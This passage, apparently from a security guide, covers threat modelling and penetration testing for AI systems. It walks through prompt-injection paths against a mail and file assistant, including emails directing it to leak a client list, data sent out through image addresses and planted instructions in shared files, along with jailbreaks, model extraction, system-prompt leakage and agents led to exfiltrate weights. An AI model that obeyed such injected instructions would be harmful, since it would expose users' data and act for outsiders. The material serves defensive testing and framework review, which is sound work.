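These questions are about what people can learn or change with the access they already have. Marshall and colleagues note that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to a query service. They warn about authenticated but "inappropriate" access, which they admit is a gray area. One example is a partner allowed to use a face recognition service that builds a deepfake generator on top of it.

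Adam Shostack, a co-author of the STRIDE article, wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that much of this guidance refines the existing steps of drawing a diagram and identifying threats. For instance, asking whether a model trains on user-supplied inputs is much like asking whether the diagram includes the training data. A team that already uses STRIDE can therefore keep its process and draw a larger diagram.

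The guidance also pairs each of the eleven attacks in the 2019 taxonomy with a parallel from traditional security, but some fit badly. It pairs one form of evasion with remote elevation of privilege, on the grounds that the attacker now controls the model, yet the same entry says the result is not necessarily an access violation or an elevation of privilege. The parallel for model stealing, which ends with a question mark, begins with "unauthenticated", although the attack consists of legitimate queries. A team that chose its controls from these parallels might respond to evasion by tightening permissions, which would not stop a permitted user. The eleven attacks also do not include prompt injection.

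Microsoft's newer guidance suggests asking which actions the system should never take. A team can answer this question before it knows how an attacker might cause those actions.

### Penetration as a broken objective

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) bases its definition of penetration on a similar idea. In a penetration test, testers attack a system with the owner's consent to learn what a real attacker could do. They usually succeed by gaining access they should not have, such as an administrator's account. Under the paper's definition, an attacker also penetrates a system by inducing AI behaviour that violates an operational objective, provided the attack is feasible under an explicit threat model. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system is supposed to maintain. It resembles the intended policy,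 written so that a tester can check it.

The definition has four conditions:

- The threat model states what the attacker can do. If the attacker is an outside user, an attack that requires editing the model's weights does not count.
- The attacker has a feasible way to influence the system within those limits.
- The influence produces observable behaviour that a learned model materially shaped.
- That behaviour causes an objective to fail, or materially contributes to its failure.

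Their example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch a company's systems for intrusions. It summarises alerts, recommends how severe they are and can update tickets. The test has six steps:

1. Define the objectives. The assistant must not downgrade or close a severe incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
2. Map the behaviour that affects them, which here means summaries, severity ratings and ticket updates.
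3. Find where an attacker could influence that behaviour. An outsider with no account can still choose the wording of a web page, email header or file name that the assistant will read when it investigates.
4. Decide in advance what counts as failure, such as recommending closure despite evidence of a break-in.
5. Run the scenarios. The testers first confirm that the assistant escalates a known severe alert. They then plant text that calls such alerts false positives, and run the same alert many times.
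6. Report the attacker's abilities, the path, the behaviour, the broken objective, the success rate and the test conditions. "The model was fooled" is too vague.

The example is hypothetical, so it has no measured success rate. If the assistant downgrades the ticket, it is a confused deputy under the three-question test, because it acts for an outsider, using a right to change tickets that the outsider lacks. The objective-based definition does not separate this from a break-in, since both can violate the same objective. The owner can use that definition to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the three-question test to help decide what to change.

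#### Whether every model error becomes a breach

When a breach is defined by a model's behaviour, Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an error only if an attacker can feasibly induce it and it violates an objective. An error with no feasible attack behind it is an ordinary quality problem. The researchers separate confirmed penetration from penetration that works only in certain configurations, and from cases where an attacker changes the model's behaviour without violating an objective. The remaining possible result is that the test finds no penetration, which does not prove that the system is secure.

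The reply is convincing as long as testers measure how often errors happen without an attack. Suppose the assistant wrongly closes 4 of 100 severe alerts that contain planted text. If it also wrongly closes about 4% of severe alerts without such text, the attacker has achieved nothing. The example has only one baseline run before the attack, and with a 4% error rate that run would show no error 96% of the time. The testers should repeat the baseline as many times as the attack.

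Attackers can also exploit some ordinary errors. Hernan and colleagues point out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random still matters, because an attacker can create the exact conditions for it. If the assistant tends to dismiss alerts about files with "backup" in the name, that is a quality problem, but an intruder can exploit it by naming a file "backup" so that the assistant is likely to dismiss the alert. Testers should therefore ask whether anyone could trigger each error on purpose.

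The definition also works only if the objectives are well chosen. If the objective is "the assistant must be accurate", any mistake an attacker induces is a breach. Conversely, a vendor could write objectives that leave out the product's known weaknesses. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject vague objectives and want owners of high-impact systems to set their objectives before testing. This keeps an owner from changing the objectives after seeing the results, but not from choosing convenient ones at the start. Some objectives have to cover a series of answers, because in model extraction each answer is correct.

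### A threat model for a mail and file assistant

Suppose a company gives its 400 employees an assistant that answers questions about their mail and shared files. When an employee asks a question, a program searches an index of that material, adds the results to a prompt, and sends the prompt to a model run by an outside provider. The assistant can also send mail and edit files.

#### Rights

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends documenting tool permissions during design. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) distinguishes between the person an agent acts for, the service account it uses and the session, each of which may have different rights. It also warns that agents often have more access than they need, for example through a calendar tool with administrator rights over a whole workspace. The table therefore lists the permissions the company has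 actually granted.

| Party | Rights | Does the task require them? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Use own mail; use files shared with them; query the assistant | Yes |
| Assistant, in an employee's session | Do anything the employee may do with mail and files | No, it never needs to delete files or change who can see them |
| Indexing service | Read every shared file | Yes, to build the index |
| Chat window | Load images from any address | No |
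| Administrators | Change the assistant's standing instructions and tools | Yes |
| Model provider | Receive prompts and return answers | Yes |
| Anyone outside the company | Send mail to employees | Yes |

#### People who can put text before the model

- The employee types questions.
- Administrators write the standing instructions.
- Anyone in the world can send an email, with text in the subject line, body, attachments or a calendar invitation.
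- Colleagues and guests can edit shared files and choose file names.
- Authors of web pages and reports reach the model when an employee saves their work in a shared folder.

Text from any of these people can also reach the assistant again later, through a draft or summary it saved. The company wants the assistant to take instructions only from the employee and the administrators.

#### Objectives

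- Nobody learns the contents of a message or file that they may not read.
- The assistant sends no mail until the employee has seen the final text and the recipients.
- The assistant never deletes a file or changes who can see it.
- Nobody can use the assistant to work out a colleague's salary.
- Every claim in a summary comes with its source.
- Mail from one sender never uses more than 1% of the assistant's daily computing budget.

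#### Attack paths

| Path | Result of the test | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with an employee's stolen password and asks for contracts | Access violation | Require a second proof of identity | The thief finds an unlocked laptop |
| An intruder breaks into a supplier's account and adds code that copies mail to a tool update | Access violation | Install only reviewed versions, with few rights | Reviewers miss well-hidden code |
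| An employee asks about a file they lost access to yesterday, and the index still contains its text | Confused deputy | Check current permissions on every search result | Somebody shared a file too widely in the first place |
| An outsider's email tells the assistant to send out the client list | Confused deputy | Let the assistant save drafts but not send them | The employee sends the draft without reading it |
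| An outsider's email gets the assistant to put file contents in an image address | Confused deputy | Load no images in answers | Another feature contacts outside addresses |
| A colleague hides an instruction in a shared file, and the finance director's assistant copies salaries into it | Confused deputy | Block copying into files that more people can read | The director pastes the salaries there by hand |
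| An outsider's email falsely says an invoice is overdue, and the assistant repeats this in a summary | Attack within permitted access | Show the source; confirm payments by phone | The employee trusts the summary |
| A manager who may see payroll totals asks for totals of overlapping groups and subtracts them | Attack within permitted access | Offer only a fixed set of totals | Totals from two months reveal the pay of someone who joined in between |
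| An outsider sends hundreds of huge attachments | Attack within permitted access | Limit processing for each sender | The outsider uses many addresses |

For the two access violations, the company can strengthen the check that the attacker got past. For the confused deputies, it can narrow what a program may do or add a check on whom the program is acting for. In the last three rows, the attacker uses only rights that the company wants people to have, so the company has fewer options. The controls for those rows limit how much someone can do or help employees notice a problem.

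The client list shows why the team has to examine whole paths. As in EchoLeak, each step is permitted on its own. The company fixes this by removing the assistant's permission to send mail, so the assistant can no longer answer routine mail overnight.

The employee's approval then becomes the main control, but it is imperfect. Employees tire of frequent requests and may also be deceived. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts. Ordinary code should therefore display the actual recipients and attachments instead of the model's description of them.

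The team also has to decide which risks to address first. Many teams multiply impact by likelihood, but Microsoft argues that this leads them to dismiss severe but rare events that will still happen in a very large service. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. A frequent problem needs an automatic control, while a person may be able to handle a rare one. Here, the stolen client list would come before the large attachments even if the attachments were far more common.

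### Testing attacks that only sometimes work

One attempt is nearly enough to test whether the assistant can delete a file, because the code that blocks deletion should work the same way every time. A model may ignore the instructions in a malicious email on one attempt and follow them on the next, so testers have to estimate how often the attack works.

Suppose testers send the assistant 300 malicious emails and none succeeds. If each email had a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Any higher rate would make this result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials when none succeeds, gives almost the same bound.

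An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and 500 emails, that is 99.3%, so an assistant that passed the 300-trial test could be almost certain to fail against somebody who sends 500 emails. The trial counts below come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

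| Success rate per attempt | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate | Attacker's chance over 100 attempts | Over 500 attempts | Over 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 63% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |

To keep the risk from 500 emails below 5%, the company would need almost 30,000 clean trials. Adding a second control often takes less work. If 1% of malicious emails produce a harmful draft and employees send 2% of those drafts, the combined rate is 0.02%, and the attacker's chance of success over 500 emails falls from 99.3% to 9.5%. This assumes employees are equally careful with every draft, but an attacker will try to produce drafts that look routine.

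#### Independent trials

These calculations assume that trials are independent, which is often false. If the 300 emails are 30 basic attacks in ten wordings each, an assistant that resists one wording will probably resist the other nine. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 emails count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

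The attacker's attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the attack always works on the four of 400 employees who use an old version of the assistant and never works on the others, so the average success rate is 1%. Sending 500 emails to one randomly chosen employee then gives the attacker only a 1% chance of success, but sending one email to every employee guarantees that the attack works on someone. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can also do better than the formula predicts.

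Trials need to be counted differently when a tester adapts in the same way. If an expert sends 100 emails and bases each one on the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would start from scratch, with a different expert or at least no shared results.

#### Whether the attacks were any good

A run of 300 failures may only mean that the testers wrote bad attacks. To check, they can send the same emails to a copy of the assistant that they know is vulnerable, perhaps with its defences switched off. If the emails fail there too, the original failures provide almost no evidence about the defences.

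One good attack campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur illustrates this with a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If each prompt on a fixed list had a 0.1% chance of causing harm in an unsafe system and a 0.05% chance in an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 harmless responses to provide the same evidence. The rates are invented, but the comparison shows why hiring a skilled attacker can be better than lengthening the list.

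The test emails should also resemble what real attackers would send. If no attack succeeds in tests with English emails, that doesn't limit how often instructions in Finnish or in an image attachment could succeed, unless there is some reason to think the assistant handles them similarly.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using the model's instructions as access control | The control column says "we told the model not to reveal it" |
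| Treating everything inside a trust boundary as safe | The flow from mailbox to prompt has no threats beside it |
| Listing attack names instead of paths | "Prompt injection" is a single row, with no sender, right or objective |
| Recording the rights a program should have | The table disagrees with the system's actual permission settings |
| Writing objectives that nobody can test | Two testers disagree about whether the same result is a failure |
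| Accepting "unlikely" as a response | A severe risk has no control and no plan for when it happens |
| Treating human approval as a complete control | Nobody has measured how many harmful drafts reviewers let through |
| Testing once | The report names an older model, prompt or set of tools than the one in use |
| Reporting only that no attack worked | The report doesn't give the number of independent trials or show that the attacks work on a vulnerable copy |

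The first mistake is tempting because instructions to a model are easy to write. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) used a game of extracting hidden text and found that about 80% of the models leaked secrets from their instructions, so a password that customers must not see should not be in the prompt.

A report can give exact numbers and still omit the one readers most need. Kaur examines a disclosure in which Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and found a problem with four of them. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts led to a problem. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that cause problems, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

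## Checking what published security frameworks cover

A company that has written a threat model for its assistant may also have to show a customer, an auditor or a regulator that it follows a published framework. The main frameworks differ in kind. NIST's attack taxonomy (NIST, 2025) and ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, are catalogues. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, publishes similar lists for language models and agents. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline requirements, and the EU AI Act is law. NIST is also drafting sets of controls for AI systems, which it outlined in January (NIST, 2026).

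The table shows where each framework puts three attacks. Under the three-question test, a thief using a stolen API key is an access violation, a customer copying a credit model by querying it is an attack within permitted access, and an outsider's email taking over a mail assistant is a confused deputy attack.

| Framework | Stolen key | Copied model | Hijacked assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Left to other taxonomies | Privacy compromise | Indirect prompt injection |
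| NIST control overlays | Ordinary controls, assumed to be in place | Controls matched to the taxonomy's attacks | Planned overlay for agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Valid Accounts | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | LLM Prompt Injection |
| OWASP list for language models | No entry of its own | Unbounded Consumption | Prompt Injection |
| OWASP list for agents | Identity and Privilege Abuse | No entry of its own | Agent Goal Hijack |
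| ETSI baseline | Access-control duties | Duties for public interfaces | Limits on the system's permissions |
| AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems only) | Attack by an unauthorised third party | Perhaps a confidentiality attack | Perhaps an input that causes a mistake |

None of these frameworks sorts attacks by whether the attacker exceeded their permitted access, though some give enough detail for a reader to work it out.

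### NIST's taxonomy

NIST sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities cover what an attacker can do, but not whether they had permission. One is "query access", which a paying customer and a thief with that customer's key both have. Another is "model control", the ability to change a model's parameters. An intruder who overwrites the weights file has it, and so does anyone who downloads published weights or pays for a service that fine-tunes a model on their own examples.

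The taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying computers to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so it does not cover stolen keys. The attacks it does cover include both access violations and attacks within permitted access. For example, some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. NIST calls this "domain hijacking", although the buyer is entitled to publish on a domain they own. Somebody who breaks into a listed website and replaces the same content commits an access violation. NIST's remedy works in both cases. The dataset's publisher also publishes a cryptographic checksum for each file, and whoever downloads the file verifies it.

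NIST's two definitions of a privacy compromise differ on whether permission matters. An attack on a predictive model causes "unintended leakage" of restricted information, while an attacker targeting a generative model "seeks to gain unauthorized access" to it. NIST lists model extraction under both. Under a literal reading, a customer who copies a credit model causes a leak, while one who copies part of a language model seeks unauthorised access, even if both send only permitted queries. The first definition is better for both cases because it is based on whether the owner intended the result.

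The taxonomy comes closer to recording permission when it separates direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. But direct attacks still include both jailbreaking a chatbot, which uses only the user's own right to send prompts, and getting an agent to run database commands that the user may not run. In the second case the agent is a confused deputy, and a permission check could stop the attack.

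NIST describes controls without requiring any. It mentions query limits and the detection of suspicious queries as defenses against extraction, but warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around them. Its suggestions against direct prompting include verifying users' identities, restricting how much detail the model returns, and designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will misbehave. It also warns that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses only at one moment. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026).

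Vassilev and colleagues released a public draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026 as Special Publication 2400-102. According to the announcement by NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. The draft's abstract lists much the same ways of sorting attacks as the current edition, and permission is not among them. Comments close on 18 December, so there is still time to ask for it to be added.

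### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that describes good security as a set of outcomes, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies those outcomes to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

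This arrangement helps a company plan its work, but it does not sort attacks. One outcome in the underlying framework is that an organisation defines its access permissions in a policy and enforces them. A lender could achieve that outcome perfectly while a customer copied its credit model. To deal with the copying, the lender has to look under other outcomes, such as monitoring. The profile is also unfinished. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still describes the project as reviewing comments on the preliminary draft. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "AI".)

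The control overlays are more specific. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adapts them for a particular use. The January outline, which is for predictive models, proposes to match the attacks in the taxonomy with controls. Each control's entry would give its place in the standard baseline, the life cycle stage it applies to, any assumptions, guidance on adapting it, and the relevant attacks. The entry has no field for the permissions an attacker starts with.

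That omission matters in one of the outline's examples, a model that screens job applicants' CVs. The entry for least privilege (giving each party only the rights it needs) is meant to make the model "only available to authorized and appropriate individuals". An applicant who words a CV to fool the model needs only the right to apply, so this control doesn't stop the attack.

Other controls on the list might help, such as validating inputs, filtering outputs and monitoring the model for odd patterns of scores. One control restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. An employer can require a file format, but it can't limit applications to trusted sources if it advertises the job publicly. Differential privacy is also listed, but it does not make a model harder to fool. NIST describes the list as incomplete, and for now readers have to work out for themselves which controls work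 against someone with permitted access.

The least-privilege entry is a sensible first step against confused deputies because it covers the rights of "users, services, models, and pipelines". A company that follows it has to examine what its models, as well as its staff, are allowed to do.

NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, still offers the January outline for download. The page lists overlays for single agents and groups of agents among the planned documents, so a company that needs controls for an agent today has to find them elsewhere.

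### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of how intruders behave. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at each step, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Its case studies describe real attacks and research demonstrations as sequences of techniques.

Because ATLAS describes attacks step by step, a reader can often tell from a case study whether the attacker violated access permissions. A case study that starts with Valid Accounts, the technique of obtaining other people's credentials, including API keys, describes an access violation. If it instead lists only the technique of reaching a model through "legitimate access to the inference API", the interface for sending it queries, the attacker may have been an ordinary customer. This check depends on the analyst recording every step, and many incident reports do not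 explain how the attacker gained access.

Some of the tactic names are misleading, however. ATLAS puts model extraction, model inversion and membership inference under Exfiltration, along with the theft of files. It puts jailbreaks under Privilege Escalation, although jailbreaking a chatbot gives the user no new rights under the access policy, so an analyst who looks for changed permissions will find none.

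ATLAS links its techniques to mitigations. Those that suit attacks within permitted access include limiting the number of queries, making outputs less precise, and training models on altered inputs. ATLAS is a catalogue, so it sets no minimum requirements. A lender can learn from it that query limits are relevant to extraction, but not whether 1,000 queries a day is too many.

### The OWASP lists

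The 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language model applications has ten entries. Some describe causes, such as prompt injection, and others describe results, such as misinformation. None depends on whether the attacker had permission.

The list has changed how it classifies model extraction. The 2023 edition had an entry called Model Theft, which covered both stealing a model's files and copying a model through queries. The 2025 edition puts copying through queries under Unbounded Consumption, together with attacks that overload a service or run up its owner's bill. This grouping makes sense for the controls, since a limit on queries helps with all of these attacks, but it fits logistic models less well because copying one took only 41 queries on average.

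The list is more useful on confused deputies. Its entry on excessive agency lists three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much independence. Among other remedies, it recommends running each tool with the rights of the user who made the request. That would stop an employee from using an agent to read everyone's salaries, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak.

OWASP's separate list for agents, the 2026 edition, gets closer to the distinction. It has one entry for agents that misuse tools they are allowed to use, and another for abuse of identities and privileges, which includes confused deputies. But the entries overlap, and EchoLeak could go under either of these or under Agent Goal Hijack, which covers attackers who redirect an agent's goals. Two companies could report the same incident under different headings, so the list is a poor basis for counting incidents and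 works better as a set of prompts for a design review.

### The ETSI baseline

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 grew out of a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles are grouped by stage of a system's life, from design to disposal, and it assigns duties to the developer, the operator and whoever controls the data. Because it classifies duties rather than attacks, it doesn't distinguish attacks that break a permission from those that don't.

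The ETSI standard contains the clearest requirement in any of these frameworks for attacks within permitted access. A developer that offers an interface to outside customers must apply controls against attacks made through that interface. ETSI's example is a limit on how fast customers can query the model, to hinder reverse engineering. The requirement applies even when access checks have worked, because these attackers are customers. The standard also tells developers to check that a model's outputs do not let users reconstruct non-public parts of the model or its training data. It tells developers and operators to give an agent only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

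The standard doesn't specify how strict these controls have to be. A million queries a day would count as a limit, but it would have no effect on most of the extraction attacks described earlier. The rule on permissions has a different weakness, since an attack like EchoLeak needs little beyond the permissions that a mail assistant's job requires. An auditor should therefore ask which attack each limit is supposed to stop and how the company chose the number.

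### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include most software for scoring people's credit or screening job applicants. Such systems must resist attempts "by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. A thief who logs in to a lender's system with a stolen password is clearly an unauthorised third party. It is less clear whether the job applicant with the carefully worded CV is one, because the employer invited applicants to submit CVs.

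"Unauthorised" could describe either the person's access or what the person does to the system. The sentence covers the applicant only in the second reading, because nobody authorised applicants to manipulate the result.

The rest of the paragraph supports the second reading. It requires security measures to address, where appropriate, data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and does not mention authorisation again. People usually submit adversarial examples through ordinary access, so the first reading would exclude much of what the list includes. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "malicious third parties" rather than unauthorised ones. A company that builds a high-risk system would be unwise to rely on the first reading.

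The term "third parties" may also exclude insiders. Suppose a loan officer keeps changing an applicant's job title until the bank's credit model approves the loan. The officer works for the bank that uses the system, so they may not be a third party on either reading. The list of attacks might still cover this case, since it describes the inputs and not the people who send them.

Whether the Act covers extraction is also unclear, but for a different reason. A customer who copies a credit model does not alter its use, outputs or performance, so the Act covers the copying only if it counts as a "confidentiality attack", which the Act does not define. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection either. A hidden instruction in a CV could count as an input designed to make the model err, but a general mail assistant is not a high-risk system merely because it can leak mail, so Article 15 may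 not apply to it.

The Act does not specify controls for any of these cases and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Article 15 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that, so a company should check which date applies to its system.

### Stolen weights and jailbreaks in developers' frameworks

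Leading AI developers also publish safety frameworks for severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it applied one standard that made the model's weights harder to steal and another that limited misuse of the model for weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) separates security controls from safeguards against misuse, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) separates security mitigations from deployment mitigations. The companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should check the current version.

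The main reason for the division is that the developer has different options after each kind of attack succeeds. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot filter its answers, monitor its use or ban them. They can also train it to stop refusing requests. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model still depends on the developer's service, so the developer can block the next request, close the account and improve the filter.

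The available defences differ too. An access check can block everyone outside the company from reading the weights, because none of them needs to. But customers need to send prompts, so the developer has to judge what the prompts and answers contain.

These frameworks sort attacks by what is at stake, the weights or the model's dangerous abilities, which only roughly matches the division between access violations and attacks within permitted access. For example, an engineer who is allowed to read the weights might copy them for a competitor. Security teams deal with this too, for instance by requiring a second person's approval or by limiting how fast data can leave the network. The speed limit works because the weights of a large model are huge files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice.

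#### Extraction by query

Neither weight security nor misuse safeguards cover the copying of a model through its answers well. The attacker never accesses the weights file, so securing it further does not help. Misuse safeguards screen for dangerous content, which a typical prompt in the copying campaigns against Claude did not contain.

Training a copy of a model from its answers is closer to theft than to a jailbreak, because the attacker ends up with a model that the original developer cannot monitor or switch off. The copy is usually weaker than the original and may lack the abilities that most worry the developer. A framework could address this by requiring developers to estimate how capable such a copy could be, and to respond to a dangerous copy in the same way however the attacker made it.

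Fine-tuning services are a related case. NIST uses the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for attacks that use these services to remove a model's refusals. A customer who has paid for the service may be entitled to change their own copy of the model. That copy often stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can still monitor it, so these attacks are better addressed by misuse safeguards.

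#### Injection into agents

Neither half of the frameworks covers prompt injection either, but for different reasons. When an attacker hijacks a mail assistant, the user is the victim, so banning the user's account would punish the wrong person. A filter for dangerous knowledge would not catch a stolen client list, and the attack does not steal or change the model's weights. Developers train their models to resist injection, but the framework versions described above set no limit on how often an injection may succeed against an agent.

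An injection can also lead to the theft of model weights, which the security half exists to prevent. Developers now use agents in their engineering work. If one of those agents can read the weights and also reads web pages, an outsider might get it to send the weights out. A company that assigns weight security and model behaviour to different teams should decide in advance which team tests for this.

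### One framework or separate ones

NIST similarly separates its security controls from its guidance on misuse, which is in the draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST (2025) proposed mapping the controls to that draft if resources permit, which would link the two but leave them separate.

A single incident can involve both access violations and attacks within permitted access, which is a reason to use one framework for both. In the Storm-2139 case, the defendants used stolen keys and then worked to get past content filters. Someone investigating the first complaint about a prohibited picture would have seen only that it came from a customer's account, not whether the customer or a thief had made it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which drew more than 400 participants in May, considered attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction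 and unintended actions. Separate frameworks also make gaps more likely, because each one can leave a case to the other. The AI Act offers a small precedent for treating the two together. Recital 115 mentions model theft and the circumvention of safety measures in the same sentence, as matters that the cybersecurity of the most capable general-purpose models should take into account.

The argument for keeping access security separate is that its results are easier to check. A tester can usually find out in a few minutes whether a customer can open the weights file, but not whether a filter stops enough jailbreaks. If a framework gave a company a single score, good filters could offset careless handling of keys, even though filters would not have stopped the Storm-2139 defendants who apparently generated nothing prohibited.

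Separation also lets specialists keep improving methods that already work. The overlay outline is written for organisations that already have the ordinary controls in place, and it adds only what AI requires. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on the identity, authentication and authorisation of agents. These are access questions regardless of what the model has learned to refuse. Misuse rules depend on judgements about which content is harmful, and access engineers have no special skill in making those judgements.

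Both arguments are sound. The case for integration is strongest for the catalogue of attacks, where a single list of complete paths would show the steps that cross from one team's work to another's, while the case for separation is strongest for requirements and test results. A company can get most of the benefits of both by listing every attack path in one place, marking each step with the result of the three-question test, and reporting its access checks separately from its misuse safeguards.

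### A checklist for frameworks

Somebody who is choosing a framework, or commenting on a draft of one, can check it against the gaps above.

| A framework should | Gap |
|---|---|
| State which rights the attacker starts with and which they gain | NIST's "query access" covers both a customer and a thief with the customer's key |
| Say plainly whether it covers authorised users and insiders | Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties" |
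| Use names that do not imply a broken permission when there was none | ATLAS puts jailbreaks under Privilege Escalation |
| Identify which controls still work when every request is permitted | The overlay outline lists least privilege and output filtering without this distinction |
| Require a reason for each numerical limit | Any limit on query speed could appear to satisfy the ETSI standard |
| Cover the rights of models and agents, and whom they act for | NIST's direct prompting attacks combine jailbreaks with confused deputies |
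| Assign extraction by query and injection into agents to a named owner | Developers' frameworks divide the work into weight security and misuse safeguards |
| Name the document that covers anything it leaves out | NIST's taxonomy leaves stolen keys to unnamed "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies" |

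## Deciding which reports count as vulnerabilities

When an outside researcher reports an attack, the company has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, who should fix it and how urgent the fix is. For ordinary software, security teams rely on three shared systems: CVE, CWE and CVSS. All three were developed around flaws in program code, and they suit access violations better than attacks within permitted access.

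### CVE, CWE and CVSS

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list of known flaws in products, each with its own number. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. A record lists the product and usually the affected versions, so people who run the product can check whether they need an update. Several hundred organisations issue the numbers, including many software makers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE program has a working group on AI, but each organisation still decides how the program's rules apply to its own AI products.

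The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake rather than individual flaws. It lists SQL injection as CWE-89 and prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The latter name implies that a developer could have neutralised the input properly, which is possible for SQL but not for language models.

CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, the basic score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

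exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

V is higher if the attacker can work remotely, X is higher if the attack is simple, P is higher if the attack needs few privileges, and U is higher if no victim has to do anything. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0 (none), 0.22 (low) or 0.56 (high). The score is 0 if the impact is 0.

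Suppose a customer copies a lender's credit model through its public interface. The attack is remote (0.85) and simple (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and requires nothing from a victim (0.85), so exploitability is 2.84. The total score is 6.5 if the scorer treats the copying as a high loss of confidentiality, and 4.3 if they treat it as a low loss. It is 0 if they enter no loss because the customer received only answers they were entitled to. Which score is right depends on the lender's intended policy, which the formula does not include.

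CVE and CVSS are most useful when somebody can repair the flaw. Users can learn from a CVE record which version to replace, and companies use CVSS scores largely to decide which repairs to make first. Both are less useful when the flaw is that a credit model's answers reveal information about the model, because any version that answers customers will reveal some.

### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

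NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's susceptibility to attack is a statistical property of machine learning and not a flaw in that model. It proposes that anyone who wants to give a model a CVE number should ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it.

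NVIDIA answers no to both questions for extraction, membership inference, evasion and jailbreaks. A model that classifies an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign is applying its parameters as trained. When a model file runs malicious code as it loads, NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the file format or the loading software, and the CVE belongs there. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately planted backdoors, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and stop using.

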